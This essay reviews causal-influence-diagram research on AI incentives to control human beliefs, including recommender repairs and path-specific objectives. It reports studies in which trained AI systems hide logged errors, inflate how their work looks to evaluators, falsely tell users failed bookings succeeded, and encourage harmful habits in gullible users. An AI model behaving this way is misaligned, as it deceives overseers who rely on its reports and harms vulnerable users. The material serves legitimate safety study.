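Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the probabilities governing the game. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, let agents disagree about the game or about each other's beliefs. Their model is a collection of multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), each of which specifies the probability that each agent assigns to every diagram in the collection. Because those diagrams also specify agents' beliefs, the model can represent what an AI thinks a human thinks the AI thinks, and so on.

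In their example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI gets a reward of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see its capabilities and is testing whether it reports them honestly. The AI wrongly believes that she can see only its report and will refuse to deploy a highly capable system. It therefore always reports low capabilities, and she rejects it whenever that report is false. Its average reward is 0.8, while honest reporting would have given it 1. This behaviour is not an equilibrium in either the diagram of the real situation or the diagram of what the AI believes.

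An AI could make a similar mistake about the code reviewer. If it thinks she trusts every report, it expects to earn 1 by always reporting *good*, but it earns 0.3 if she has already worked out what it is doing. Its behaviour depends on the update rule it attributes to her, which may not be the one she uses.

Foxabbott and colleagues show that equilibria still exist in their models, but argue that these equilibria often predict implausible behaviour when agents' beliefs are inconsistent. They propose limiting how many layers of belief each agent considers and working out best responses from the deepest layer upwards. If the deepest layer is a reviewer who trusts reports, the AI above her always reports *good*, and a reviewer who expects such an AI stays at 0.3. The number of layers therefore determines whether the AI expects to gain from inflating its reports. The path test can't account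 for this because it needs a single graph, and Foxabbott and colleagues' models have none for the whole structure.

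## What the absence of a path guarantees

The path test is sound for every update rule, so a designer who finds no path through a belief can rule out an instrumental control incentive on it without a theory of how people form opinions or data on the system's future users. This suggests that designers, who usually have more control over the reward than over how users think, could change the reward until no path runs through users' beliefs.

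### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply this strategy to their recommender system, in which the posts the AI shows a user affect her clicks both directly and through her opinions. If the AI's reward is the number of clicks, a path runs from the posts through her influenced opinions to the reward. The AI might use that path by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

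Carey and colleagues observe that the AI's incentive to influence a user's opinions needs two links, one from the posts to her opinions and one from her opinions to the reward. Designers can't do much about the first link, but they can remove the second by rewarding the AI for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. The posts still change what she thinks, but no arrow leads from her changed opinions to the reward. The direct arrow from the posts to the predicted clicks remains, so the AI still has a reason to pick posts she would like.

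Armstrong and Gorman criticise this repair in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), but a comment on their post gives an example in which it works. The AI picks five posts and offers them one at a time, each through a link at the end of the previous page. The user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and a link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading one panda post she clicks every later panda link.

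Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks. Five panda posts get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an AI rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. A model of her original opinions gives every panda link a 0.4 chance of a click and predicts about 0.66 clicks in total, so the repaired AI shows cats.

The repaired AI makes the same choice however the panda posts affect her:

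| Chance of clicking later panda links, after reading one | Real clicks from five panda posts | Predicted clicks from five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (she falls for pandas) | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 (no change) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0 (one was enough) | 0.40 | 0.66 |

To predict what the original AI would do, an engineer would have to know whether one panda post raises the chance in the first column to more than about 63 per cent. To predict what the repaired AI would do, she needs to know only the user's initial opinions.

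### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this repair into a general method. They call part of an AI's environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should have, and it may be unethical to try. A path-specific objective avoids the problem by rewarding the AI only for effects of its action that don't run through the delicate variable.

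Computing it takes two runs of a model, much like the definition of the incentive:

1. Choose a default action, run the model with it, and note the value of the delicate variable.
2. Run the model again with the action under consideration, but hold the delicate variable at the value from the first run. The resulting utility is the AI's reward.

The definition uses this kind of nested counterfactual to measure an incentive that the AI already has, but here the counterfactual is the quantity that the AI maximises. The delicate variable has the same value for every action the AI compares, so for the purposes of the reward no path leads from the action to that variable, and the variable passes the path test.

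Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the held value. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself, or freeze it at its current value. The recommender's model of original opinions is an example of freezing. With all three methods, the held value must not depend on the AI's action, because that dependence would restore the path.

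In the paper's simplest test, an AI tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary optimal AI pushes the person into the river. If the reward is instead calculated as though the person stays on the path, the short way is worth nothing, so the AI goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the AI takes the short way, so it still responds to the delicate variable (the person's position) but doesn't use it as a means to the reward.

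This method would not be much use for the AI that reports to the code reviewer. Its reporting rule affects the reward only through her credence, so all rules earn the same reward when her credence is held fixed. The AI would then have no reason either to mislead her or to be honest with her. The repaired recommender still has a reason to prefer some posts to others only because posts also affect the predicted clicks directly. The reviewer's AI would need its reports to affect its reward in a way that doesn't depend on her credence, such as through a later audit that compares them with how the code performed.

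### When the diagram is wrong

The proof covers only models that fit a given diagram, so it offers no protection if the real system has an arrow that the diagram lacks. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers know much of the causal structure because they built the system. This reply seems strongest for the reward function's inputs, which the repair depends on and which designers know because they write the function. One missing link is enough to rule out an incentive to influence a belief, and designers can check that neither the posts nor the frozen model of the user changes when her opinions do.

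Two people can draw different diagrams of the same machine and get different results from the test. Carey describes a Q-learner, a system that learns to estimate how much reward each decision will bring in each situation and then picks the decision with the highest estimate. If the diagram's utility node is the reward itself, a path runs from the decision through the next state of the world to the reward, and the test flags that state. If the utility node is instead the learned estimate, which depends only on the current situation and the decision, no path runs from the next state to utility, so the test doesn't flag that state.

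The machine behaves identically in both cases. Its estimates came from rewards it received through the next state, so, as Carey notes, any harmful influence on that state may still be finely tuned to its objective. He writes that further research is needed to determine which variables an analyst should treat as decisions. Until then, a finding of no incentive deserves less trust when the utility node is something a system has learned, such as the recommender's predicted clicks.

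### What the click predictor has learned

Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must estimate whether the *original* user would click, without including the effect of posts she has read since. In the panda example, suppose engineers train the predictor on records of users who saw five panda posts in a row. Each user receives the first link, and the 40 per cent who click on it receive four more, so the average user receives 2.6 links and clicks on 2. A predictor that ignores the order of the posts would put the chance of a click on a panda link at 2/2.6, or about 77 per cent, and the repaired AI would then show pandas.

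The AI still has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The predictor is fixed, so nothing this user thinks can change the reward. But the AI picks the same posts as an AI with that incentive would, because the records contain the results of changing earlier users' minds. Kenton and colleagues pointed out this dependence.

The proposed remedies all have drawbacks. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that assumes posts are independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post. The second would bring the panda estimate back to 40 per cent. The commenter who devised the panda example replies that real posts aren't independent, and that one post per user leaves so little data that recommendations may become much worse.

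Carey's thesis defines the reward more carefully, as the number of clicks the user would give if she had seen only *inert posts*, which leave her preferences alone. This is the right quantity, but nobody can observe it because real users don't see only inert posts, and experiments can't reveal it without further assumptions. Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues (2022), who found one set of assumptions that makes it possible to infer a user's opinions from gradual shifts in her behaviour over a long series of interactions. That approach requires a model of how her opinions change. The path test lets a designer ignore the update rule when looking for an incentive, but building a reward that matches the cleared diagram may require estimating that rule.

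### Proxies for a belief

In 2020 Carey and colleagues qualified their own repair by warning that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy may lead to the same decisions. Armstrong and Gorman develop this warning into the most detailed objection to the repair.

Their example is a mobile game in which an AI chooses each new player's opponent to maximise what the player then spends. One manipulative tactic is to match her with a better player who carries an expensive item. She loses, blames the item, and buys one. The fix is to hold her ranking of the items at what it was before the match and reward the AI for the purchases predicted from that ranking.

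In the first version of the story, the game sells a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player knows they are equivalent. Losing to the flashy sword would make her overrate it, but with her original ranking she would buy the cheaper one whichever opponent she met. The repaired AI predicts the same purchase either way and has no incentive to manipulate her. (It has no incentive to avoid doing so either. Armstrong and Gorman remark that such methods often allow bad policies and only remove part of the motive for them.)

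In the second version, the expensive item is a mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently, so watching an opponent fight with one also begins to teach her how. The match now changes both her ranking and her skills. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the AI faces this problem:

| Her ranking | Skill she is learning | What the AI observes | Prediction if purchases follow ranking | Prediction if purchases follow skill |
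|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | sword | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| favours the mace | mace | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| original | mace | never happens | $5 | $20 |

The repaired reward for choosing the opponent with the mace depends on the last row, for which the AI has no data. The data it does have fit both the prediction that purchases follow her ranking and the prediction that they follow her skill, because the two change together in every real match. If the AI has learned that purchases follow ranking, the repair works. If it has learned that they follow skill, it expects $20 and pushes the mace on her as before, because her skill has become a proxy for her ranking.

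More varied data would only partly help. A few players may learn the mace while keeping their original ranking, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. An AI that relied on such cases would choose everyone's opponents based on the purchases of players like this artist.

The framework's developers agreed in part when they replied in the comments. They wrote that an AI without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The incentive captures whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. To clarify this, they renamed the "control incentive" from their 2020 paper the "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, since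 the AI can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The developers conceded that there might be subtleties there.

Both sides seem right about different things. The theorem still holds, because the AI gains nothing from the change in the player's ranking under either prediction. If skill drives purchases, the AI has found a second path, and the designers protected too few variables. If ranking drives them, the AI's prediction is false, and ordinary play won't correct it. The inert posts raised the same difficulty, since the repaired reward depends on a situation that doesn't occur.

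Another comment proposes holding the player's skill fixed as well. That closes this route, and designers could do the same for any others they find. But each variable held fixed leaves the AI with less influence over its own reward, and the commenter notes that picking opponents at random would be easier. Armstrong and Gorman prefer counterfactuals about a random future event, which is independent of anything the AI does now and so can't have a proxy among the present variables.

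### Beliefs that change as a side effect

Even with a correct diagram, a clean predictor and no proxies, the AI may change what people believe. The definition of an instrumental control incentive counts only effects that reach the reward. Suppose the user in the panda example initially prefers pandas and clicks on those links with probability 0.6. The repaired AI expects about 1.38 clicks from pandas and 0.97 from cats, so it shows pandas. She comes to love them as much as the user in the original example did, although this change doesn't increase the AI's reward.

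Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a delicate variable to also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to affect it badly. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type out a command before deleting files prevents accidents but won't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit variables that can likewise withstand accidental influence but not deliberate influence.

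They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they note that this could fail if the content that most interests a user, given her current views, would also radicalise her. Proving stability is an open problem. Stability depends on how people update their beliefs in response to what they see, even though the update rule made no difference to the incentive.

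Their simulation of a recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article, shows an unstable case in which users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. All three ways of holding preferences fixed in the reward slowed the drift by similar amounts without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate system causes more because it shows people the same topics more often.

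Carey addresses side effects with the impact incentive. An AI has an impact incentive on a variable if it changes that variable by more than a set threshold compared with a baseline policy, whether or not the AI benefits. If the baseline is "always show cats" and the threshold is low enough, the AI that shows pandas to a panda lover has an impact incentive on her opinions.

The repaired recommender fails the graphical test for this incentive because the posts affect both the user's opinions and the predicted clicks. It would pass only if the posts didn't affect the user's opinions, and Carey and colleagues thought designers could do little about that effect. This test gives a stronger guarantee than the path test, but a recommender whose posts people read will rarely pass it.

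Designers can instead limit the impact by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the user's opinions move away from their baseline. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive, because the penalty adds an arrow from the user's opinions to the reward. The AI now has a reason to steer those opinions to keep them where they would have been.

The better remedy depends on the harm. To stop the AI from manipulating people to earn clicks, Carey favours a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests. But extremist material may appear because politically motivated creators produce it, rather than because the recommender gains by promoting it. Designers may then want the AI to actively protect users' opinions by suppressing that material. Carey recommends the penalty for this purpose, although the path test would flag the resulting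 design.

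## What the presence of a path leaves open

Carey's penalty fails the path test because it gives the AI a reason to protect users' opinions, so the test can flag a belief that is not in danger. Theorem 18 establishes only that at least one model of the diagram has the incentive. The arrows leave out the facts that determine whether the incentive is strong, whether it favours misleading people, whether the AI would be deceiving them, and whether a trained AI will act on it.

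### How strong the incentive is

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their theorems don't help compare the strength of different incentives. They say this limitation comes with an advantage, since the theorems hold even when nobody knows the quantities involved. To calculate an incentive's strength, one has to specify the functions and probabilities.

The number matters most when another incentive opposes it. Suppose the AI that reports to the code reviewer has the credence reward and can choose between rule 1 (honest) and rule 2 (which also reports *good* for 3/7 of bad work). The company now audits a random tenth of reports and subtracts 5 from the AI's reward for each false report of *good* it finds. The diagram gains a node A for the audit's finding, with arrows into A from the quality Q and the report S, and an arrow from A to the reward U. Under rule 2, 30 per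 cent of all reports are false, so the expected penalty per report is 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.15, compared with zero under rule 1.

| Reviewer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 before fines | Rule 2 after fines | Better rule for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Credulous | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2 |

The path test flags the reviewer's credence in all three rows. But to keep the AI honest, the fine must exceed 4 with the reviewer who neglects the base rate and 10 with the credulous reviewer, so a fine of 5 is enough for the first and too low for the second. To set the fine, a company therefore has to know something about how its reviewers update their beliefs.

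The middle row also shows that an AI can have an incentive to control a belief and still report honestly. If the AI followed rule 1 but the reviewer's credence were held at its value under rule 2, the expected reward would be 0.42 instead of 0.30. The two sides of the inequality differ, so the instrumental control incentive is present, but the audit outweighs it.

The size of an incentive depends on which alternative decision the optimal policy is compared with, so an AI with several alternatives has several numbers. Without the audit, an AI that could also report *good* every time would earn 1 from the credulous reviewer, which is 0.7 more than honesty and 0.4 more than rule 2. The size also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward and fine by ten makes the incentive ten times as large without changing the AI's behaviour. It therefore makes sense to compare two incentives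 within one model, or an incentive with a fine, but not the raw numbers from two AIs with unrelated rewards.

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library for causal influence diagrams that can do some of this arithmetic. The user lists the arrows and identifies the decision and utility nodes, and the library applies the path test and the other graphical tests. If the user also supplies the possible values of each node and the probabilities at every node except the decision, the library can find an optimal policy, compute expected utility with or without an intervention, and quantify the value of information.

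For instrumental control incentives, the version of the library that Fox and colleagues describe can only check whether a path exists. Measuring the incentive's size would require the nested counterfactual, whose two runs share the same values of the exogenous variables, and the library stores conditional probabilities rather than functions with exogenous inputs. Fox and colleagues list support for structural causal models, and with it a quantitative version of this incentive, among the likely extensions. The original reviewer diagram doesn't need that extension, because an engineer can compute the expected utility of each reporting rule and subtract, as in the worked example.

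### Which way it points

The AI did best by telling the conservative reviewer the truth, so an incentive to control a person's belief can favour informing that person. The same can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people rate an AI's work and training steers the AI towards what they rate highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where those people see only part of what the AI did. The paper's evaluator reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the work by how good she expects it to be. Training then favours the policy whose logs look best to her.

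In one of their examples, an AI has installed Python on a user's computer and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. The AI can quit without trying, try while logging only errors, or try while logging everything. The evaluator dislikes long logs, so a success with full logging is worth less than 5.

If the AI logs only errors, the log is empty both when installation succeeds and when the AI quits. How she rates an empty log depends on how likely she thinks it is that NumPy is installed. The following figures assume that installation succeeds half the time and that a long log carries a penalty of 1.

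| What the AI does | True expected value | How it looks if she gives a silent log a 10% chance of success | How it looks if she gives it a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tries, logging only errors | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries, logging everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The AI does best by quitting if the evaluator is trusting, because she assumes that it succeeded, and by logging everything if she is distrustful, so that she knows exactly what happened. Its best choice changes at a trust of 30 per cent. The policy that is actually best, trying while logging only errors, never serves the AI best, because quitting always looks better to her.

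Lang and colleagues define the two failures in terms of the evaluator's errors. Her *overestimation error* is the average amount by which she rates the work above its true value, counting only the cases where she rates it too high. Her *underestimation error* is the same measure for cases where she rates it too low. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases her overestimation error and looks better to her, and *overjustification* if it decreases her underestimation error but has a lower true value.

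They then prove a theorem about an AI that people train on such ratings as though the evaluator saw everything. The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same log entry. If a policy is best according to her ratings but not in truth, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in truth but not according to her ratings. The theorem does not establish which, because that depends on how she interprets what she sees.

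Overjustification is a failure even though it makes her beliefs more accurate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

### When hiding an error pays

Their other main example concerns concealment. An AI has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. It can quit, which is worth 0, or attempt the installation with errors either logged or suppressed. A failure subtracts 5 from the payoff if it appears in the log and 5 + *r* if the AI hides it, where *r* is how much the evaluator minds concealment. A successful installation looks the same either way.

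If the AI hides a failure, the evaluator sees a log that stops after the driver. She thinks there is a probability *h* that it hides a failure, and otherwise assumes that the AI never tried. The log therefore looks worth −*h*(5 + *r*) to her, whereas an open failure looks worth −5. Hiding errors pays if

h(5 + r) < 5, or h < 5/(5 + r)

If *r* is 1, the AI gains from concealment unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. If *r* is 0, meaning she doesn't mind concealment as such, the AI gains unless she is certain.

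Suspicion can also lead to overjustification. Suppose that *h* is 0.9, that *r* is 1, and that the installation has only a 10 per cent chance of success, so the AI ought to quit. Quitting also leaves a silent log, which now looks worth −5.4. That is worse than an open failure, so the AI openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid appearing to hide something.

The arrows are the same for every value of *h*. The AI's command affects the state of the computer, which affects the log, which affects the evaluator's belief, which affects the rating. A path runs through her belief whether the AI gains by hiding errors, admitting them or making a show of candour.

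### Controlling a belief and deceiving someone

A tutoring program rewarded for a student's confidence in a true theorem has a path from its lessons through her belief to its reward. The AI that fixes faults before reporting that the code is good has a similar path through the belief of the person who trusts its report. Both benefit from changing a belief, but few people would call either deceptive.

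Definitions of deception require more than the presence of a path. Lang and colleagues adopt one from Park and colleagues, who define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of something other than the truth. The tutor does not meet this definition, because the student comes to hold a true belief. Lang and colleagues trace another line of work to *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023), which defines deception in causal models of games and also takes intention into account.

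Falsity needs some care when the belief is a credence. One can apply the two estimation errors to the code reviewer by counting good work as 1 and bad work as 0 and comparing her credence with the truth. Under rule 1, all three of the reviewers below make no errors. Under rule 2 they do:

| Reviewer | Overestimation error under rule 2 | Underestimation error under rule 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
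| Bayesian | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Credulous | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last column shows the AI's incentive under the credence reward without the audit. The average credence exceeds the true frequency of good work by the difference between the two errors, and the AI receives that excess as reward. Relative to honesty, rule 2 is deceptive inflation with the last two reviewers but not with the Bayesian, because it doesn't make the work look better to the Bayesian on average. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this for their setting, where the apparent value of every policy equals its true value if the evaluator knows the AI's policy and reasons ideally. They call this case unrealistic.

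The Bayesian's case is harder to classify under the approval reward. The AI doubles its reward by choosing rule 2, and her overestimation error rises from 0 to 0.15 because, for some of the bad work, her credence that it is good is 0.5. But she knows the rule, and exactly half of the work to which she assigns that credence is good. Whether this is deception depends on whether a credence that is correct given her evidence, but too high for the batch she is judging, counts as a false belief. The AI's choice seems closer to selecting which evidence to give her than to deceiving her.

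### The reason for the act

Intention also depends on why the AI chose one policy over another. Carey's two definitions of intent each compare the chosen policy with a worse one. With *additive intent*, the worse policy would be as good as the chosen one if it had the chosen policy's effect on the variable. With *subtractive intent*, the chosen policy would no longer be better if it had the worse policy's effect. The lecturer did not intend to influence attendance under either definition.

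If no single variable is enough, the definitions use a minimal sufficient set of variables. Carey introduces the subtractive version and shows that the additive one is equivalent to earlier definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and by Ward and colleagues in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

The audited AI shows how intent differs from an instrumental control incentive. Its reward is the reviewer's credence minus any fine, and it chooses between rules 1 and 2 as before.

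| | Reviewer neglects the base rate | Credulous reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rule and its expected reward | rule 1, 0.30 | rule 2, 0.45 |
| Other rule and its expected reward | rule 2, 0.27 | rule 1, 0.30 |
| Other rule, with the credence from the chosen rule | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Chosen rule, with the credence from the other rule | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Additive intent to influence her credence | no, since 0.15 is below 0.30 | yes, since 0.60 is at least 0.45 |
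| Subtractive intent to influence her credence | no, since 0.42 is above 0.27 | yes, since 0.15 is at most 0.30 |

The AI has an instrumental control incentive on the credence of both reviewers, but it intends to influence that credence by its choice of rule only with the credulous one. With the other reviewer, it reports honestly to avoid fines. If the audit's findings were held at what they would be under rule 1, the expected reward of rule 2 would rise from 0.27 to 0.42, which is more than honesty earns, so the AI intends to influence the audit.

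The definitions of intent also use a different model. An instrumental control incentive depends on how the world works, while Carey evaluates intent in a model of what the agent believes. Suppose the AI mistakes the reviewer who neglects the base rate for a credulous one. It chooses rule 2, expecting to earn 0.45, but earns 0.27. The AI intended to influence her credence, even though it would have earned more by reporting honestly.

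An AI can intend to influence a belief without deceiving anyone. With the conservative reviewer and the approval reward, an AI limited to rules 1 and 2 intends to influence her credence, and does so with accurate reports. To establish deception, we must show both that she comes to believe something false and why the AI brought this about. The path test cannot show either, because intent has the same path criterion as the incentive and the arrows don't show which beliefs are true.

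### What trained systems do

An instrumental control incentive is a property of optimal policies, and training may not find an optimal policy. How closely a system's behaviour follows its incentives depends partly on how thoroughly the training method searches the possible policies.

Lang and colleagues tested their thresholds by fitting a reward model to the choices of a synthetic evaluator, then computing the best policy for that reward exactly. They repeated this for different levels of suspicion and different penalties. In the CUDA example, the AI switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the results matched the theory except in four cases, where the AI logged everything when the theory predicted it would quit.

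Language models learn by trial and error, which is a much rougher search. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. This small chatbot had already been trained by its developers to behave safely. Another language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the chatbot learned to make its replies more like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

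In one set of conversations, Williams and colleagues had two kinds of users ask a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the harmful habit, and the others didn't. The chatbot could also read background notes, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist and the others as independent. The causal structure was the same for both kinds, since the chatbot's reply affected the user's reaction and that reaction determined the rating, but the function that turned a reply into a reaction differed.

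When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give appropriate advice to the rest. The average incentive to encourage harmful behaviour must have been small, because the chatbot had nothing to gain from doing so with 98 per cent of users. But the chatbot responded to the incentive it had with each kind of user, so the average would have predicted its behaviour poorly.

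The chatbot treated gullible, or "gameable", users differently even when it was not told who they were. In a follow-up, Williams and colleagues gave both kinds of user identical opening messages and background, so the only clues came from the users' replies. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

If harmful encouragement raises the rating by *g* with a gameable user and lowers it by *l* with anyone else, it raises the expected rating whenever the chatbot's probability that the user is gameable exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). The errors occur because a chatbot that can't be sure who is gameable will sometimes encourage the wrong person. Williams and colleagues expect the two percentages to change with the share of gameable users, which affects that probability.

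They point out that paid annotators are harder to target. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. In a causal influence diagram, one could represent the human's type as a node with an arrow to her reaction. If the chatbot can read a user's history, a path also leads from that node to the chatbot's decision, but there is no such path for an anonymous annotator. A test for response incentives would therefore distinguish the two cases, although the path test flags the human's reaction in both.

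### Where behaviour and incentive part

In the experiments, training also produced less manipulation than the incentives would suggest. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, even though an AI that plans many messages ahead has more ways to influence a user. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. A system may therefore have an incentive to manipulate people but not have learned how.

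Changing the training can also change the form the influence takes. In another set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a flight, a hotel or a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The user could not see this, and she tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to tell her that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In both cases it influenced what the user believed in order to avoid a bad rating.

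Testing a trained system may therefore not reveal whether it acts on a flagged incentive. Scores on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often didn't change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of the therapy chatbot's users were gameable, its scores were the same as before. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A benchmark won't detect that behaviour if it doesn't include the kind of user the chatbot has learned to target.

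The chatbot's written reasoning was no more reliable a guide to its intent. When Williams and colleagues had it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Some of this reasoning showed a willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as proof of intent, because earlier research found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Carey's definition of intent requires a model of the AI's beliefs, and this reasoning is too unreliable to provide one.

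All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some of the situations were artificial. The booking tool, for example, always failed. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma-2 models too, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that targeting can emerge, but the percentages are little guide to how often it happens in deployed systems. Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

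### What a flag is good for

A flag from the path test leaves many questions unanswered, but the test is still worth running before modeling the human, mainly because it uses only the arrows and so takes almost no work.

The test also narrows down where designers need a model of the human. Fox and colleagues apply it to a diagram of the recommender system that includes the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and her opinions after reading the posts. It flags only the later opinions. The designers therefore don't need to know how the user formed her original opinions, but they do need to find out how posts change her opinions and how that affects her clicks. If they already know the direction of those effects, they may be able to work out the incentive's direction from signs on the arrows, without a full model.

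Besides measuring the incentive, a model of the human can improve training. Lang and colleagues reran their examples with a training method that correctly modeled how the evaluator interpreted silent logs. Ordinary training had produced the wrong policy in all four reported cases, and the new method produced the right one in three. In the fourth, the AI still hid its errors. The evaluator's ratings were compatible with more than one reward, and more feedback could not have shown which was hers.

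The model of people's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that where the ratings identify the reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But they expect a realistic model to be hard to build, since beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. They suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to the reward.

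The experiments with gameable users suggest that the model also has to cover unusual people. In the therapy conversations, a model of the average user would have described 98 per cent of users well but missed everyone the chatbot harmed. Designers who can't supply a model that covers such users can still act on the flag by changing the reward so that no path runs through the user's beliefs.
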